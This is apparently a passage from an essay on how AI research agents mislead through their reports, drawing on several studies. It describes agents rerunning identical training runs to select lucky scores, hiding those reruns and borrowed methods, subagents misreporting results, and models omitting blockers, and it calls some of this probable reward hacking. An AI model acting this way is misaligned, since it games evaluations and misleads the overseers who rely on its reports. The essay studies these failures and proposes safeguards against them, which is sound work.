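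A program that had all six scores could do this calculation and flag the second sentence. But suppose the agent had trained the model 20 times with the new method and reported only the best run. If the runs are equivalent and their scores follow a normal curve, the best of *n* runs exceeds their average by an expected

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

standard deviations, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *x* and Φ is the area to the left of *x*. The table gives the result for several values of *n*, with no real improvement in any of them.

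| Equivalent runs | Expected excess of the best (standard deviations) | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |

Five tries are enough to produce the whole gain by luck. An agent could also report the best three of its 20 runs as "three runs". Their average would be about 0.7 points too high, and they would look unusually consistent, with an average range of 0.4 points instead of the 0.8 expected from three ordinary runs.

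The third sentence explains the gain but contains nothing a checker could trace or recalculate. The explanation would sound just as plausible if the gain were luck and there were nothing to explain. It may also make the second sentence easier to believe, since explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answers in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

### Agents that reported the best of many runs

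Two leading agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did something very close to this in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and no internet access, to invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training. The technique had to beat a strong baseline. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

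Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and at similar training times, the part of its gain that counted under the rules was 15% of SDPO's. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its report mentioned the reruns only briefly, and for only some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they could not tell how much of it was due to intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

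Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This makes the problem worse, because the run that does best on one dataset may not do best on another, and there may be no single model that achieved all the reported scores. Tracing the scores to their runs would not expose the selection, since each score comes from a real run.

The reports also barely mentioned the existing work they drew on, and they described the techniques' mechanisms at length even though those mechanisms did little. Owen and Bye found that the reports were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

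Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, though it contributed little to the score. All of this evidence comes from a single research task, so it shows that leading agents can report selectively but not how often they do.

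### Explanations that an agent's own data contradict

A result can also be sound while the explanation for it is false. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons, two kinds of particle, both produce light as they pass. The agent had to find out whether muons and electrons could be told apart by the arrival times of the photons (particles of light). Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made four each.

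In four of the 20 Claude attempts and three of the eight Gemini attempts, the data the agent presented supported its result, but the agent's explanation contradicted that data or went beyond the conditions that supported the explanation.

Three Claude agents made the same mistake in concluding that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had measured the share of an event's photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of the time between its first photon and its last. For particles passing 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons.

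The simulation's output shows the reverse. Within a nanosecond of the first photon, 37% of a muon's photons had arrived, compared with 17% of an electron's. The agents' measure was misleading because an electron event at this distance registers about eight times as many photons as a muon event. With so many photons, a few are likely to arrive very late and lengthen the event, so its first quarter covers more time and includes most of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles yield about four photons, the difference disappeared.

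These agents never calculated the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond. The contradicting evidence was in the raw data, not in a table they had ignored, so someone who read only the report would have had little reason to question their explanation.

In the fourth Claude case the contradiction was easier to see. Eulig had included a false statement about electrons in the prompt, and all five agents that received it rejected it after looking at the data. One of the five then justified using the spread of arrival times as its measure by claiming that muon light has an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.7 nanoseconds. An agent can correct one error using the data and still make another in the same report.

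The study has one annotator and one simulated experiment, and Eulig claims only that such failures exist, not that they are common. The agents could carry out the analysis when they knew what to measure. All five Claude agents that received the right formula used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where there were too few photons.

### Large conclusions from small experiments

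Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8, at a very high reasoning setting, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

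The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent's mistake is the same as concluding from six runs that a method has no effect.

The unsupported conclusions did not come from false numbers. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents (additional copies of the model that work on parts of the task) misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when experiments went against them.

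In its last review, the AI reviewer also objected that negative results from six hand-designed statistics do not establish that the model's internals offer no advantage. Over about 15 rounds of review, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing better experiments. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it reviewed only two papers, both bad, so this doesn't show whether it could tell good research from bad.

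The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had worked on the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also ran experiments too small to answer the question.

Unsupported conclusions were common before reasoning models, too. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested Sakana AI's AI Scientist running on GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. They asked it to research ways to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

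One experiment tested a way to estimate a model's accuracy with less computing. The standard method splits the data into a fixed number of parts, while the adaptive method adjusts that number. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts but always used two, and it did not rerun the standard method for comparison. It then presented the adaptive method as superior, although by design that method can save energy but not perform better. Another paper cited a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of greater efficiency, without discussing whether the difference could be due to chance or what the increase in memory use meant.

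The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. So its rejections mostly reflected a tendency to reject papers in general.

### Obstacles that the report leaves out

An agent can also mislead by omitting what went wrong. If half the test data were missing in the invented case and the agent evaluated its models on the rest without reporting the gap, both accuracy figures would be real, but readers would assume they covered the full test.

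In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two alignment tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

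That makes this one of the easier faults to correct, at least when the developer thinks to ask for the information. The result also shows that a newer model can report its difficulties less fully than an older one while matching it on most other tests. But the tests did not cover scientific reports, and both generations are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the change.

### Whether reasoning makes these errors harder to spot

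Testing this directly would require reports that present identical results with simpler or more elaborate arguments, or reports on the same experiments written by models with and without reasoning.

Kirgis and colleagues made a comparison close to the second design. Before the main study, they ran both projects with Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning. Those runs had the same basic failings, along with much worse writing and a shallower reading of earlier research. This fits the idea that reasoning can hide errors, since the presentation improved more than the judgment behind it. But the evidence is very weak, because there were only two runs of each kind, the researchers had also changed the agents' software in between, and they thought the earlier papers too poor to send to the graders. The better writing also didn't mislead the graders, who found the final papers dense and unclear and confidently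 rejected them.

Some of the AI Scientist's papers had placeholder text where the conclusions should have been, which a reader would spot at once, whereas the selective reporting in InnovationEval came to light when researchers examined the agents' work. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the systems are about two years of progress apart and differ in almost everything else.

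However, InnovationEval also provides evidence that written reasoning can make an unsupported conclusion easier to detect for someone who has access to it. Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints was in its transcript, and Sol's and Fable 5's reasoning revealed that their methods came from earlier work. Someone who receives only the finished report sees a polished argument and does not see these admissions.

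These evaluations of research agents did not measure whether reasoning makes scientific errors harder to spot. That claim is therefore an inference from experiments on trivia, exam problems and images.

### What can stand in for a checker

No checker can settle the third sentence of the invented report, but several practices can catch part of what a checker would.

One safeguard is to fix the plan before the first run, including the number of runs, the measure of success and the point at which training stops. If the plan lists three runs and the logs contain 20, a simple program can detect the difference. But the agent must not be able to overrule the plan. In the personas project described by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but stopped after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first method. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in this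 respect. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

Repeating runs enough times guards against luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes choosing a good output, which takes only a few attempts, from ranking different setups, which takes tens of runs. It also tested its outputs on data from a later year, which showed how much the tuning data had exaggerated each gain. In the invented case, if the agent's best run was only lucky, training again from new starting points would on average remove the whole gain.

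*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) recommends publishing the noise in the evaluation and the variation between runs, so that readers can judge whether a claimed margin is meaningful. In the invented report, a standard deviation of 0.5 next to the averages would have cast doubt on the second sentence. But repeating an experiment does not correct a wrong explanation. If the Claude agents in Eulig's study had simulated a million more particles at 10 metres, their misleading measure would still have favoured electrons.

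If a report discloses every run, readers can correct for selection themselves. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 20 runs can expect about 1.9 standard deviations of it to be luck. Beel and colleagues propose that AI-generated studies include logs of the prompts, every code change, and the runs the system abandoned. Agents can keep such logs more easily than people can, because software can record each step as it happens.

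*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. The manuscripts, code, data and reviews are public. In the first participating laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total. This is encouraging, but the number of corrections does not measure how many wrong claims remained.

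AI will do much of the checking of such archives. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many of the known errors in papers evaluating public policies AI reviewers could find. The first reasoning models found about 30%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99% in the part of the test where each paper had a single error. This large improvement weakens the claim that nothing will catch a mistake in a report. But these percentages don't account for false alarms, which the study measured on an earlier model. Such a test also has to use errors that somebody has already identified, and nobody had identified the flaw in the muon explanation until Eulig recalculated the photon shares.

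For explanations, the best substitute is a new experiment whose outcome would differ if the explanation were false. In a simple version that Eulig proposes, one uses the agent's explanation to predict which way a result should go under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then runs the simulation under those conditions. For example, one Gemini agent argued that electrons' arrival times should always be more spread out than muons', but at 20 and 25 metres the muons' arrival times were more spread out.

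This test exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. The other three were found only by calculating the correct measure, which a researcher working on a new problem would not know. Eulig also designed both checks after finding the faults, so catching all seven does not show how many faults the checks would catch elsewhere. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, because a false one can predict the right direction.

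A good experiment also tests rival explanations. In Sol's case, the rival explanation was training time, and comparing the methods at similar training times left less than half of the apparent gain. In the invented case, the agent could run the method without the component that affects rare words, and run the baseline with longer training. The agent based its explanation on six runs. Testing it with these two setups and the original method and baseline would take 48 runs, 12 for each setup.
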